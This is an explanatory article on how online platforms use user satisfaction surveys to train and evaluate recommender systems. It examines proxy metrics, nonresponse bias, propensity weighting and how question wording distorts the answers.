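# Surveys as a measure of user satisfaction and regret: what they capture and where they fail

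## What do satisfaction surveys ask, and why are the answers called ground truth?

YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and other online platforms ask a small share of their users short questions about whether a video was worth their time, how today's visit went, or how satisfied they are with the service. The companies use the answers to check whether a change to the product has pleased people, and increasingly to train the software that picks what everyone sees next. In both cases, they treat the answers as showing what people value.

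Platforms survey users because of how feeds work. A feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos in an app, which software sorts separately for each person. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explains the steps in *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description it updated in June 2026. The software gathers the posts that a user's friends, groups and Pages have shared, and a lightweight model narrows them to about 500. Other models predict how the user will react to each post. The software combines those predictions into a single score for each post and sorts the posts by score.

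Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop that brought academics together with staff from seven large platforms. They give the usual core of the score as a weighted sum, which looks something like this:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

Each P is the estimated probability that the user will take a particular action on an item, and each w is the weight given to that action. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10, a holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.30. A provocative post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.45, so it ranks higher. Real formulas often have hundreds more terms, but most large platforms still rank mainly by predicted engagement, which means what users do with an item,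 such as clicking, liking, sharing or watching.

People spend more time on feeds ranked for engagement, but it is unclear exactly what they stay for. Cunningham and colleagues note that when Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months.

### From clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that drew views. YouTube admitted that year that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that people went on to watch. Cristos Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building the recommendation system, gave an example on YouTube's blog in 2021. A tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise them, but it shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan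 tries another video and finds the same thing. The data recorded a click each time, even though neither video had the highlights.

In 2012 the company put watch time into the ranking. Views dropped by 20% at once, and the time people spent watching went up.

Clicks had served as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one nobody can measure directly. A measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and YouTube's trouble was an example of it. Suppose a video's click rate is the quality of the video plus the pull of its thumbnail. In a random sample of videos, the better ones get more clicks, so clicks seem a decent measure of quality. But software that picks the few videos with the most clicks also selects for strong thumbnails, and the more selective it is,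 the more it gets of both quality and thumbnail pull. Once creators notice this, they improve their thumbnails, because that is easier than improving their videos, and the link between clicks and quality weakens even in a random sample.

Watch time was a better proxy, but still an imperfect one. By 2012, some creators were shortening their videos in the hope that a higher share would be watched to the end, while others padded theirs to collect more minutes. Goodrow also complained that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Facebook's staff had similar worries. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". That claim relies on both engagement data and a survey asking people whether they liked what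 they saw.

### The questions

Cunningham and colleagues divide survey questions by what they are about. Item-level surveys cover a specific post or video, while user-level surveys cover a session, a period of use, the platform, or the user's attitudes and life in general.

Most recent published work is on item-level surveys. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, compares three questions about videos, with between 58,000 and 77,000 answers to each from 18 countries. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, uses a single question with three possible answers. The table compares the wording of these questions with that of some broader ones.

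| Object | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One video | "Was this video worth your time?" (Completely, Mostly, Somewhat, Barely, Not at all) | Bakhshi and colleagues |
| One video | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" (A great deal down to Not at all) | Bakhshi and colleagues |
| One video | How likely the user is to return "to view more posts like this" (Very likely to Very unlikely) | Bakhshi and colleagues |
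| One video | "Are you satisfied with this video?" (Satisfied, Dissatisfied, Uncertain) | Li and colleagues |
| A kind of post | "Is this kind of post good for the world?" | Facebook, 2020, in Cunningham and colleagues |
| Today's visit | "Which of the following have you experienced on your YouTube homepage today?" (for instance, too many clickbait videos) | YouTube, 2023, in Cunningham and colleagues |
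| The platform | Whether Facebook "Cares about You" | Facebook, in Cunningham and colleagues |

Questions about life satisfaction are broader still. The World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, asks people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole these days, on a scale from 1 to 10. Such questions don't mention a platform, so researchers need another way to connect the answers to one, usually an experiment.

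The best-known data on regret came from volunteer reports rather than an ordinary survey. For the *YouTube Regrets Report* by Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, volunteers flagged 3,362 videos between July 2020 and May 2021, and 71% of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. These volunteers went looking for regrettable videos, unlike a random sample of viewers asked about whatever they happened to watch.

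Even similar questions can be asked about different sets of videos. Bakhshi and colleagues showed theirs after randomly chosen videos, including ones the user had skipped. Kuaishou's appears only after the user has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so videos that people skip immediately are never rated. An 80% satisfaction rate would therefore mean something different in each survey.

Platforms struggle to use the broad questions, even though they seem closer to what matters. According to the workshop, most changes to ranking shift users' reported satisfaction with a platform too little for an experiment to detect reliably, and an internal Facebook document from 2020 called such measures "often too noisy" for everyday product decisions. An answer about one video can also be attached to that video, which is necessary for training a ranking model. Platforms have therefore used item-level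 answers as training data and user-level answers mostly to check results.

### How YouTube and Facebook came to use them

YouTube was already using surveys in its ranking work when Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019) described the system that picks the next video in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*. Their model predicted engagement, such as clicks and watching, and separately predicted what they called satisfaction behaviours, which were likes, dismissals and ratings. Staff set the weights between these predictions by hand. The team judged new versions in live tests by time spent and survey scores. The largest model they tried raised time spent by 0.45% and the survey score by 3.07%, compared with a smaller model of the older design.

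In 2021 Goodrow described how YouTube asked viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, then asked why they had rated it high or low. Only videos with four or five stars counted towards what the company called "valued watchtime". Since few people answer, YouTube trained a model on the answers it had to predict the missing ones, and tested the predictions against real answers held back from training. Goodrow added that the judgments of human evaluators can override satisfaction. For example, YouTube does not want to recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat, even if a viewer may be very satisfied with it.

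Facebook's best-known survey question, from 2019, asked people which posts were worth their time. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) announced in May that the company would now rank links higher if it predicted people would find them worthwhile. Facebook did the same for photos and videos in August. It also asked people to list their closest friends, looked for behaviour that went with the answers, such as appearing in the same photos, and used those patterns to guess everyone else's closest friends. In July 2020 it extended the method to content people did not want to see.

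In April 2021, Gupta announced tests of further survey questions in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*. They covered whether a post was inspirational, which topics people wanted more or less of, and what kinds of posts spoiled the feed. Gupta argued that surveys give a more complete picture than likes and comments because they largely happen outside the immediate reaction to a post. Five years later, at the same company, Bakhshi and colleagues asked their question directly after the video, while the emotional response was still fresh, and considered that timing a strength. Both choices are defensible, but they measure slightly different things.

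YouTube's help pages in 2026 list satisfaction surveys among the primary signals for recommendations, and YouTube gives "long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of the system's two goals. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that predicted answers to an interest survey now help to rank Reels, its short videos. Yet the predictions listed in Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, as of June 2026, are all of behaviour: watching, liking, skipping, hiding and asking to see less. Meta states that the list is partial, so the survey model may well be in use but not listed. Either way, most of what Meta says it predicts is still behaviour.

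### Ground truth, and four things it can mean

In machine learning, ground truth is the data treated as correct when training or judging a model. For a model that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, the ground truth is a set of labels, which anyone can check by looking at the photographs. Recommender systems have long used behaviour as ground truth. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant way of evaluating these systems treats clicks and similar actions as the ground truth for satisfaction. Newer survey work uses people's answers instead. Bakhshi and colleagues write of "survey-based ground truth", and Li and colleagues hold that an answer directly reflects the user's true satisfaction.

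There are decent reasons for the promotion. The person answering is the one who had the experience. A platform can also choose at random whom to ask and about what, whereas a small fraction of users and items accounts for most engagement. But nobody who doubts an answer can go and look at the satisfaction. "Ground truth" describes the job the answers do in training, and it is easy to slide from there to the idea that somebody has checked them. Four things tend to run together under the name:

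- *Reflective value*: the worth the user would assign to the video after informed, unhurried thought.
- *The potential answer*: what the user would say if a survey with a given wording appeared at a given moment.
- *The recorded answer*: what the user did say, which for almost every viewing does not exist.
- *The predicted answer*: a model's estimate of what the user would say.

Suppose a man watches crash videos until one in the morning. If a survey had appeared, he would have answered that they were "Mostly" worth his time, but he wasn't shown one. Instead, a model trained on other people's answers gives the last clip a high score because he watched it to the end. At breakfast, he thinks he should have gone to bed. The ranking uses only the model's score, which predicts the answer he would have given that night and doesn't include his opinion the next morning.

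Each step can introduce error. Wording, timing and lack of thought can make the potential answer differ from reflective value. People who ignore surveys may differ from those who reply, which would make the recorded answers a poor guide to the potential ones. A model can also predict answers wrongly. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured something close to this last error on MovieLens, a film-rating site. Members had forecast how they would rate films they had not seen, and 551 of those forecasts could be compared with a later rating. Members knew things about their future answers that the data did not contain. Their forecasts correlated at 0.69 with their eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger models trained by the researchers.

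### Reliable and valid

Survey researchers put two demands on any measure. Reliability is consistency: the same person, asked the same thing about the same video under the same conditions, should give the same answer. Chen and colleagues offer a useful way of seeing what gets in the way. They write a person's rating of a film as

rating = common appeal + the person's habits with the scale + personal match + noise of the occasion

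where the noise covers mood, company, the evening in question and the imprecision of turning an experience into stars. In the standard theory of tests, reliability is the share of the variation in answers that is not noise. If noise makes up 36% of the variation, reliability is 0.64, and the answers cannot be expected to correlate with anything else at more than the square root of that, 0.8. With many answers about one video, the noise largely averages out.

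A measure is valid if it captures what the people using it think it captures, and averaging more answers doesn't make it more valid. Someone who gives every video five stars is perfectly reliable, but their ratings don't help a platform learn which videos are good. If every viewer rates videos that flatter them slightly too high, the average of a million ratings for those videos will be precise but still too high.

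Testing whether the answers are valid means comparing them with something else, and the result depends heavily on what that is. Li and colleagues checked that people who tapped "Satisfied" also showed more positive behaviour towards the video than they usually did, and that people who tapped "Dissatisfied" showed less. They take this as support for using the answers as reliable supervision. But they describe the same behaviour elsewhere as noisy and biased, and those faults were their reason for surveying people. Some agreement is reassuring, since answers unrelated to anything people do would be suspicious, but if agreement were perfect, the survey would add nothing to the behavioural data. The most important cases are those where the answer and the behaviour disagree, and this check cannot show which of them is right.

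Bakhshi and colleagues had eight people think aloud while answering, and seven could consistently tell the question about returning from those about "worth your time" and interest match. Answers to it correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest match, so it is related to but distinct from both. The researchers then tested all three questions against whether the user came back to watch videos the next day. A model without any survey answers predicted this correctly 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised accuracy to 83%, while adding "worth your time" left it at 78%.

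That settles which question a company should use to predict retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. But "worth your time" could still measure value at least as well, because a viewer can learn how to fix a tap from a video, consider it completely worth the time, and not open the app again for a week.

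## Who answers, and can the missing answers be corrected for?

Every answer in those comparisons came from someone who chose to reply, and very few people do. Li and colleagues report that on Kuaishou, a questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires. That is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google recommendation system whose users answered roughly 2% of surveys. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 0.6% of the people surveyed inside LinkedIn's mobile app answered.

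Platforms could survey users more often, but each survey interrupts the user. LinkedIn compared members who saw surveys with members who did not, and found that the surveys lowered its business metrics in the short term. The effect faded if the company left long enough gaps between surveys.

A survey can be fairly accurate with a small number of answers. If 220 people picked at random all replied, the share who were satisfied would usually fall within seven percentage points of the true figure. But when satisfied and dissatisfied people reply at different rates, the survey misstates that share, an error called nonresponse bias.

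Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 people, of whom 6,000 are satisfied and 4,000 are not. Satisfied people answer 3% of the time, which gives 180 answers. Dissatisfied people answer 1% of the time, which gives 40. The platform sees 180 satisfied answers out of 220, or 82%, when the truth is 60%. Duan and colleagues give a formula for this error, which amounts to

error = (1 − r) × (average among those who answered − average among those who did not)

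where r is the response rate. Here r is 2.2%, and 59.5% of the people who stayed silent were satisfied, so the error is 0.978 × 22.3, or about 22 points. When almost nobody answers, the first factor is close to 1 and the error is practically the whole gap between the two groups.

Asking more people doesn't remove this bias. With a million people and the same response rates, the result is still 82%, and only the margin of error shrinks, from about five points to half a point. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared survey estimates with official vaccination records. One survey, which recruited people through Facebook's feed, collected about 250,000 responses a week, yet by May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with a first Covid vaccination by 17 percentage points. Estimates from a panel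 of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses, stayed close to the official figure.

The same researchers break the error of any survey into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n the number of answers, and σ the spread of opinion in the population. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether the survey records it. In the example above, ρ is 0.067, which would look negligible in most research, but it makes the 220 answers about as accurate as a random sample of five people in which everyone replies.

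### Who is keener to reply

Christakopoulou and colleagues found that response rates rose with satisfaction scores. People who ignored the survey left no score, so this must mean that groups of surveys with higher average scores also had higher response rates. This suggests that satisfied people are more likely to answer, but it can't show how the people who didn't answer within each group felt.

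The pattern may differ elsewhere. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) notes that a permanent feedback button is more likely to attract people who are pleased or displeased than people with neutral opinions. At LinkedIn, people actively looking for a job answered 0.96% of the time, against 0.16% for other members. Their score was also 22 points higher on a scale from −100 to 100, calculated as the percentage of people very likely to recommend the service minus the percentage unlikely to. Duan and colleagues warn that people who dislike a redesign are more likely to answer a survey in the new version than in the old one.

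A platform that only wants to rank videos can tolerate this bias if it affects every video in the same way. If satisfied viewers are always three times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, all the scores are too high but the order is correct. The order can be wrong when that ratio varies between videos. For example, a cookery video that satisfied 60% of its viewers would score 82% with the three-to-one ratio. A political video that satisfied 70%, but made the rest angry enough to answer just as often as the satisfied viewers, would score 70% and rank below the cookery video, despite satisfying a larger share of its viewers.

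The vaccination survey had a similar problem. The correlation between its ranking of American states by vaccination rate and the official ranking was only 0.31 in March 2021, though it rose to 0.78 by May. The survey's estimates of change were also unreliable, because its error had grown from only a few points in January.

Some imbalances arise earlier, when a company chooses whom to survey, and are easier to fix. If LinkedIn sent a survey about its search tool to a small fixed share of each day's searchers, someone who searched every day would be about 30 times as likely to receive it in a month as someone who searched once. LinkedIn avoids this by considering only each member's first search of the month, though this doesn't correct for differences in who replies.

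### Weighting the answers

Google's researchers tried to correct for the missing replies with propensity weighting, which counts each answer in inverse proportion to the estimated chance of getting it. Their satisfaction model predicts a survey score from features of the user (such as recent activity and favourite topics), the item (such as its topic and popularity) and the context (such as the device and time of day). Ordinary training adjusts the model to make this sum, called the loss, as small as possible:

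loss = Σ ℓ(s, ŝ), over all answered surveys

Here s is the score the user gave, ŝ is the model's prediction, and ℓ is a penalty for the gap between them, such as its square. The weighted version is

weighted loss = Σ (1/p) × ℓ(s, ŝ), over all answered surveys

where p is the estimated probability that this user would answer a survey about this item in this context. An answer from someone with a 4% chance of replying counts 25 times, and one from someone with a 1% chance counts 100 times.

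To see why this works, suppose a person who is shown a survey answers it with probability p. If they answer, the penalty ℓ is multiplied by 1/p and added to the sum. Otherwise nothing is added. The expected contribution is therefore p × (1/p) × ℓ = ℓ, the same as if the person had been certain to answer. Across all the surveys shown, the weighted loss therefore equals, on average, the loss the company would have calculated if everyone had replied.

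The company doesn't know p, but it does know who saw a survey and who ignored it. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore gave their neural network two heads, meaning two sets of final layers that share the same representation of the user, item and context. The satisfaction head trains only on answered surveys. The response head trains on every survey shown, with r equal to 1 for an answer and 0 for none, and minimises

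response loss = −Σ [r × log p + (1 − r) × log(1 − p)]

The two heads train together on the sum of the weighted loss and the response loss, and the response head supplies the weights for the satisfaction head.

Since 98% of surveys went unanswered, the response head had few answered surveys to learn from. The team discarded most of the unanswered ones to get equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then rescaled the predictions to match the real response rate. The head learned faster this way and predicted replies better.

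Weighting also makes estimates noisier. A person with a 0.1% chance of answering would count 1,000 times, so one careless tap could noticeably change the model. The team therefore clipped the weights, using the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rates as limits. If those were 1% and 2.5%, all weights would lie between 40 and 100, and the person with the 0.1% chance would count 100 times instead of 1,000. Clipping brings back some of the bias, especially for the people least likely to reply. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), which covers the same technique for clicks and similar data, describes choosing suitable propensities as a major challenge.

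In offline tests, the weighted model predicted scores better for surveys that were estimated to be unlikely to get an answer, and no worse for the others. But the tests could only use answered surveys, so they don't measure how well the model predicts scores for the many reluctant users who didn't reply, who may differ from those who did.

The live test covered everyone. The team grouped users by how often they had answered past surveys and compared the new model with the unweighted one. Unsatisfying engagement fell most among people who had answered less than 0.84% of the time. It also fell in almost every other group, but rose slightly among those who had answered most often (2.6% to 4.8% of the time). This is better evidence that weighting helps, but the paper doesn't explain how the team calculated unsatisfying engagement, describing it only as an indication of a dissatisfying experience.

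### What the weights depend on

Christakopoulou and colleagues write that the estimate becomes unbiased when the propensity scores are accurate, which is a stricter condition than it sounds. The table shows what weighting would produce for the 10,000 people in the example, given different information about them.

| What the platform can observe | Estimated chance of answering | Weighted estimate (truth: 60%) |
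|---|---|---|
| Something that perfectly separates satisfied from dissatisfied people | 3% and 1% | 60% |
| Who finished the video: 80% of satisfied people and 30% of dissatisfied people | 2.6% for finishers, 1.6% for the rest | 78% |
| Nothing related to satisfaction | 2.2% for everyone | 82% |

With perfect information, the 180 satisfied answers count 33.3 times each and together represent 6,000 people, while the 40 dissatisfied answers count 100 times each and together represent 4,000. If the information isn't useful, every answer gets the same weight and the survey result doesn't change.

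The middle case is closer to real life. Finishing a video is a fairly good sign of satisfaction here, but adjusting for it removes only four of the 22 points of error. The response model predicts exactly how often finishers and non-finishers answer, so comparing its predictions with actual response rates would reveal no problem. To remove the bias, the model would need accurate response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied people separately, and nobody can check those without knowing how the people who didn't answer felt.

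Whether weighting can correct for missing answers depends on why people reply. If long-standing users answer more often and like the service more, and nothing else links answering to satisfaction, weighting by length of membership corrects the bias. But if satisfaction itself prompts people to answer, the platform needs other data that show who is satisfied, and it ran the survey because its other data didn't show that well enough.

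Researchers can rarely measure how much bias remains after adjustment, but *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) did. Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of adults to a survey about work during the pandemic, and the researchers could look up the earnings and employment of everyone invited, including those who didn't respond. About 47% of those invited online took part. Their working lives differed substantially from those of the people who didn't. Adjusting for many background characteristics did little to narrow the gap, and some widely used weighting methods widened it.

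Raising the response rate didn't solve the problem either. The agency randomly offered some people a better chance of winning a prepaid card, which raised participation from about 46% to 52%. But the extra participants were even less like the non-participants than the people who took part for smaller rewards.

The Norwegian result shows that a long list of characteristics can miss most of what matters, even in a careful survey with a response rate more than 20 times Google's. It doesn't show that weighting fails on platforms, because employment is very different from satisfaction with a video, and a platform with someone's viewing history may have better information to weight by than a statistics agency does.

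### Corrections at LinkedIn, Meta and TikTok

LinkedIn weighted its app survey by whether members were looking for a job and how active they were. This lowered its recommendation score by 6.5 points in the United States and 10.9 in Germany, but by only 0.6 in India. A second method, regression, gave similar results, but this is limited reassurance because both methods relied mainly on the same two characteristics and would miss the same biases. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much bias is left, and that finding out would usually mean finding another way to reach the people who didn't respond.

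At Meta, Bakhshi and colleagues used covariate balancing. Their model predicts who answers, as an ordinary response model does, but they also fit it so that, after weighting, the people who answered resemble the whole group in age, region, time on the platform, and how much they watch and engage. After the team trimmed extreme values, the weighted averages for respondents differed from those for the whole group by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on every characteristic. If users' ages had a standard deviation of 12 years, the average ages would differ by less than 1.2 years.

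That is a good match on the listed characteristics, but satisfaction isn't one of them. If satisfied and dissatisfied people in the worked example had the same mix of ages, regions and habits, the match would be perfect but the estimate would still be 82%.

Weighting makes an estimate more uncertain even when it corrects for missing answers. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023) describes Meta's free software for weighting surveys, which reports the size of this increase. In the worked example, the correct weights would make the 220 answers about as precise as 167 equally weighted ones.

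*USM* by Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describes TikTok's correction for missing answers. The app asks some users whether they liked a video, and others whether it was suitable for TikTok. One model predicts the answers, and a separate "survey-submit" model predicts whether the user will submit one. The number of surveys the user has submitted before is among the second model's most important inputs. TikTok then weights each answer by the inverse of the predicted probability that the user would submit it.

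The researchers measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. For the quarter of cases least likely to get an answer, weighting raised the AUC for the satisfaction survey from 0.71 to 0.855. As at Google, the test could only include people who were unlikely to answer but did.

Yu and colleagues also tested the predictions against likes, shares, dislikes and reports, which people can give whether or not they answer surveys. In this test, adding weighting to an already improved model raised the AUC by only about 0.005 for each type of survey. These actions are imperfect signs of satisfaction, so the small gain doesn't prove that weighting achieved little. Still, the much larger gain came from a test limited to people who answered surveys.

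The team also corrected the measure it used to judge live experiments:

corrected complaint rate = Σ (1/p) over answers with a complaint ÷ Σ (1/p) over all answers

In live tests, the share of survey answers complaining of sexual content fell by 1.44% before this correction and by 3.9% after it. Yu and colleagues take the larger fall as support for their method. But the survey-submit model supplied the weights for both training and evaluation, so any errors in it affect both. The larger figure would be more convincing if the evaluation weights came from a different source.

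### When the experiment changes who answers

Companies often use surveys in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a product and compare the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but the people who answer may still differ between groups, because they decide whether to answer after using different versions.

Suppose two groups of 10,000 people are each 60% satisfied. In the group with the old version, people answer as in the worked example, and the survey shows 82% satisfied. The new version annoys dissatisfied people a little more, so 2% of them answer instead of 1%. That group's survey has 180 satisfied answers out of 260, or 69%. The company sees a drop of 13 points, although both groups are equally satisfied. A change that made dissatisfied people less likely to answer would look like an improvement.

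Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, tested possible corrections for missing answers in 5,000 simulated experiments of 10,000 people each. The new version had no effect on satisfaction, but it raised the response rate from 9% to 15% and changed the mix of people who answered. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true effect of zero in the favourable case, where the researcher can observe every characteristic that affects both satisfaction and answering.

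| Method | Average error across simulations (points) | Typical error in one experiment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Propensity weighting | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Predicting everyone's answer from their characteristics | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| Combining prediction and weighting | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| Choosing weights until a classifier cannot tell respondents from the full group | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Propensity weighting removed only about a fifth of the false effect. Two other methods were almost exactly right on average, but they typically missed by six points in a single experiment, and a company runs each experiment only once. When the researchers supplied only distorted versions of the characteristics, the typical miss for those two methods was about ten points.

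The simulation represents one invented population, so its exact numbers won't apply to a real platform. It does show that a method can be given every relevant characteristic and still leave most of the false effect in place.

The corrections were more accurate when they estimated only how the new version affected people who used it and answered the survey. With full information, propensity weighting was off by 0.8 points on average, and the best method by 0.4. That may be accurate enough for some decisions, but it leaves out the 85% of people with the new version who didn't answer.

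Another approach is to give a range instead of a single estimate. In 2009 the economist David Lee published a method that does this for people who would answer under either version. Suppose 9% of users answer with the old version and 63% of them are satisfied, while 15% answer with the new version and 70% of them are satisfied. If everyone who would answer with the old version would also answer with the new one, then 40% of the new version's respondents would not have answered with the old one, but nobody knows which 40%. Removing the most satisfied 40% leaves 50% satisfied, and removing the least satisfied 40% leaves 100%. The new version's effect on satisfaction in this group could therefore be anything from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 37.

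Even that range assumes that the new version never discourages anyone from answering. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) describes this assumption as unlikely to hold where people have several reasons to respond or not. A redesign might make some people keen to give feedback and make others feel they have no time for it.

### People who have left

All these weighting methods require everyone to have some chance of answering. When p is zero, 1/p is undefined and there is no answer to weight. Kuaishou therefore can't correct for videos that users skip too quickly to see a questionnaire, unless it assumes users would have rated those videos like the ones they kept watching.

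Surveys shown inside an app also miss people who have left. Cunningham and colleagues report that some platforms ask about a session at the start of the next one, so someone who deletes the app after a bad evening on it is never asked about that evening.

Suppose again that 6,000 of a platform's 10,000 users are satisfied, and a change to the feed drives away 2,000 of the dissatisfied ones. Even if everyone who remains answers honestly, measured satisfaction rises from 60% to 75% (6,000 of 8,000), although nobody is happier. The platform would notice losing a fifth of its users at once, but a slow loss is easier to miss when new people keep joining.

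LinkedIn had a milder version of this problem when it replaced its mobile app in 2015. A year later, about 5% of users were still on the old app, so the company couldn't ask them about the new one. It weighted the answers to represent all recent users, assuming that people who hadn't switched would have answered like similar people who had. Yet Duan and colleagues had found that the two groups tended to differ considerably in how they used LinkedIn and in the scores they gave.

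Email can reach some people that a survey inside an app misses. LinkedIn emails its general satisfaction survey to a sample of members active in the past 180 days, so the sample can include someone who stopped visiting five months ago. But people usually answer emailed surveys even less often than those inside a product, and someone who has given up on a service has little reason to open its emails.

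## How much depends on the wording, and who chooses it?

Survey results would depend on the wording even if everyone answered. Several workshop participants quoted by Cunningham and colleagues said that users often give significantly different answers when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would anger other people. They said the same of "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?"

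Survey researchers have long asked respondents about other people to get around embarrassment. Someone who won't admit to being angry may still say that a post would anger others. But a viewer who laughs at a rant about cyclists can truthfully say that it didn't make them angry and that it would make other people angry. The gap between answers to the direct and indirect questions therefore doesn't show how many people were hiding their feelings.

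Researchers also use quite different questions to measure what they call the same thing. In *The Serendiptionnaire*, Binst and Smets (2026) look at attempts to measure serendipity, which they define as a lucky encounter with something both refreshing and enriching. The most common questionnaire doesn't ask about serendipity. Its designers suggested using its novelty questions instead, because they thought the distinction would confuse people. Other teams asked whether an item was surprising, or whether the person could have found it alone. They all concluded that their systems had produced serendipity, though a film can be new to someone and still bore them.

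To write better questions, Binst and Smets watched 27 people use apps such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, then asked how they understood each question. They did this in three rounds of nine people, rewording the questions after each round until people understood them as intended. Meta held eight interviews about its question on returning, all with people in the United States, but ran the survey in 18 countries. The team checked the translations by having them translated back into the original language, which catches wrong words well but may miss differences in how people understand correctly translated questions.

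### Why most answers are a 4 or a 5

The answer options matter too. Several workshop participants said it was hard to get anything other than a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. They considered "worth your time" a low bar that in practice didn't separate videos somewhat worth watching from those very much worth watching. One YouTube survey dealt with this by using strong praise for most of the options: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

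When nearly all answers are high, a platform needs many more of them to tell two videos apart. Suppose 90% of viewers rate one video 4 or 5, and 94% rate a better one that high. The platform needs about 370 answers per video before that difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If stricter answer options lower those shares to 20% and 40%, about 40 answers per video are enough. At Kuaishou's rate of less than one answer per 10,000 views, collecting 370 answers takes at least 3.7 million views of each video, and collecting 40 takes at least 400,000.

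Stricter answer options seem to make ratings more informative. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) reports a randomised trial on a large marketplace for freelance work. Clients who had finished a job saw an extra feedback question with randomly varied wording and answer options. On the numeric scale, 80.6% of freelancers got the top score. On the verbal scales, which had top options such as "Best Freelancer I've Hired", fewer than 36% did. Clients were also up to 30.8% more likely to rehire someone after giving the top verbal rating than after giving the top numeric one, so the top verbal ratings went to people whose work clients valued more.

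Garg and Johari attribute this to people's dislike of being dishonest. A client can give five stars to mediocre work without feeling dishonest, because five stars has come to mean "acceptable", but calling the same person the best they have ever hired would be a lie. The site's public ratings had risen from below 4 stars to about 4.8 over nine years, whereas answers to the new question didn't drift upwards during the test.

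Some of this may not apply to videos. Clients may feel pressure to be kind because a freelancer's income depends on ratings. A viewer answering a private survey has less reason to worry about the creator. But viewers probably do share the habit of giving top marks to anything acceptable. Superlative options also have a drawback, since four of YouTube's five options are at least "good" and the scale therefore can't separate a dull video from one the viewer wishes they had never seen.

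Companies also treat people with no clear opinion differently. Kuaishou offers an "Uncertain" answer, which Li and colleagues say reduces the noise from forced choices. Meta's question about returning has a neutral option, but Bakhshi and colleagues excluded those answers from training because they made the model worse at telling positive answers from negative ones. The model was therefore not trained directly on reactions to videos that left people indifferent, and such videos could make up much of a feed.

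### Agreeing, hurrying and looking good

People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe an experiment in which about 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In another randomly chosen group, 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. If the two groups held the same views, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements.

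Facebook once used an agreement scale, a format that can encourage people to agree regardless of the statement. *Facebook asks users if they think it's 'good for the world'* (2018) describes a poll about the platform as a whole, with answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Newer questions mostly avoid this format. Meta's question about returning includes both possibilities, "likely or unlikely", but "Was this video worth your time?" includes only the favourable one.

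Hurried answers are another problem. Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak (2009) put the same blocks of questions at randomly chosen points in a web survey. When the questions came later, people answered them faster, wrote less and gave more uniform answers. A single question can't tire anyone like that, but it interrupts someone who wants to see the next video, so they may hurry from the start.

Meta shuffles the order of the options, which stops careless taps from always favouring the same answer, but those taps still shrink the differences between videos. If a fifth of people tap at random on a five-point scale, a video that would have had 90% of its answers in the two highest ratings gets 80%, and one that would have had 50% gets 48%. The videos still rank correctly, but the gap between them falls from 40 points to 32.

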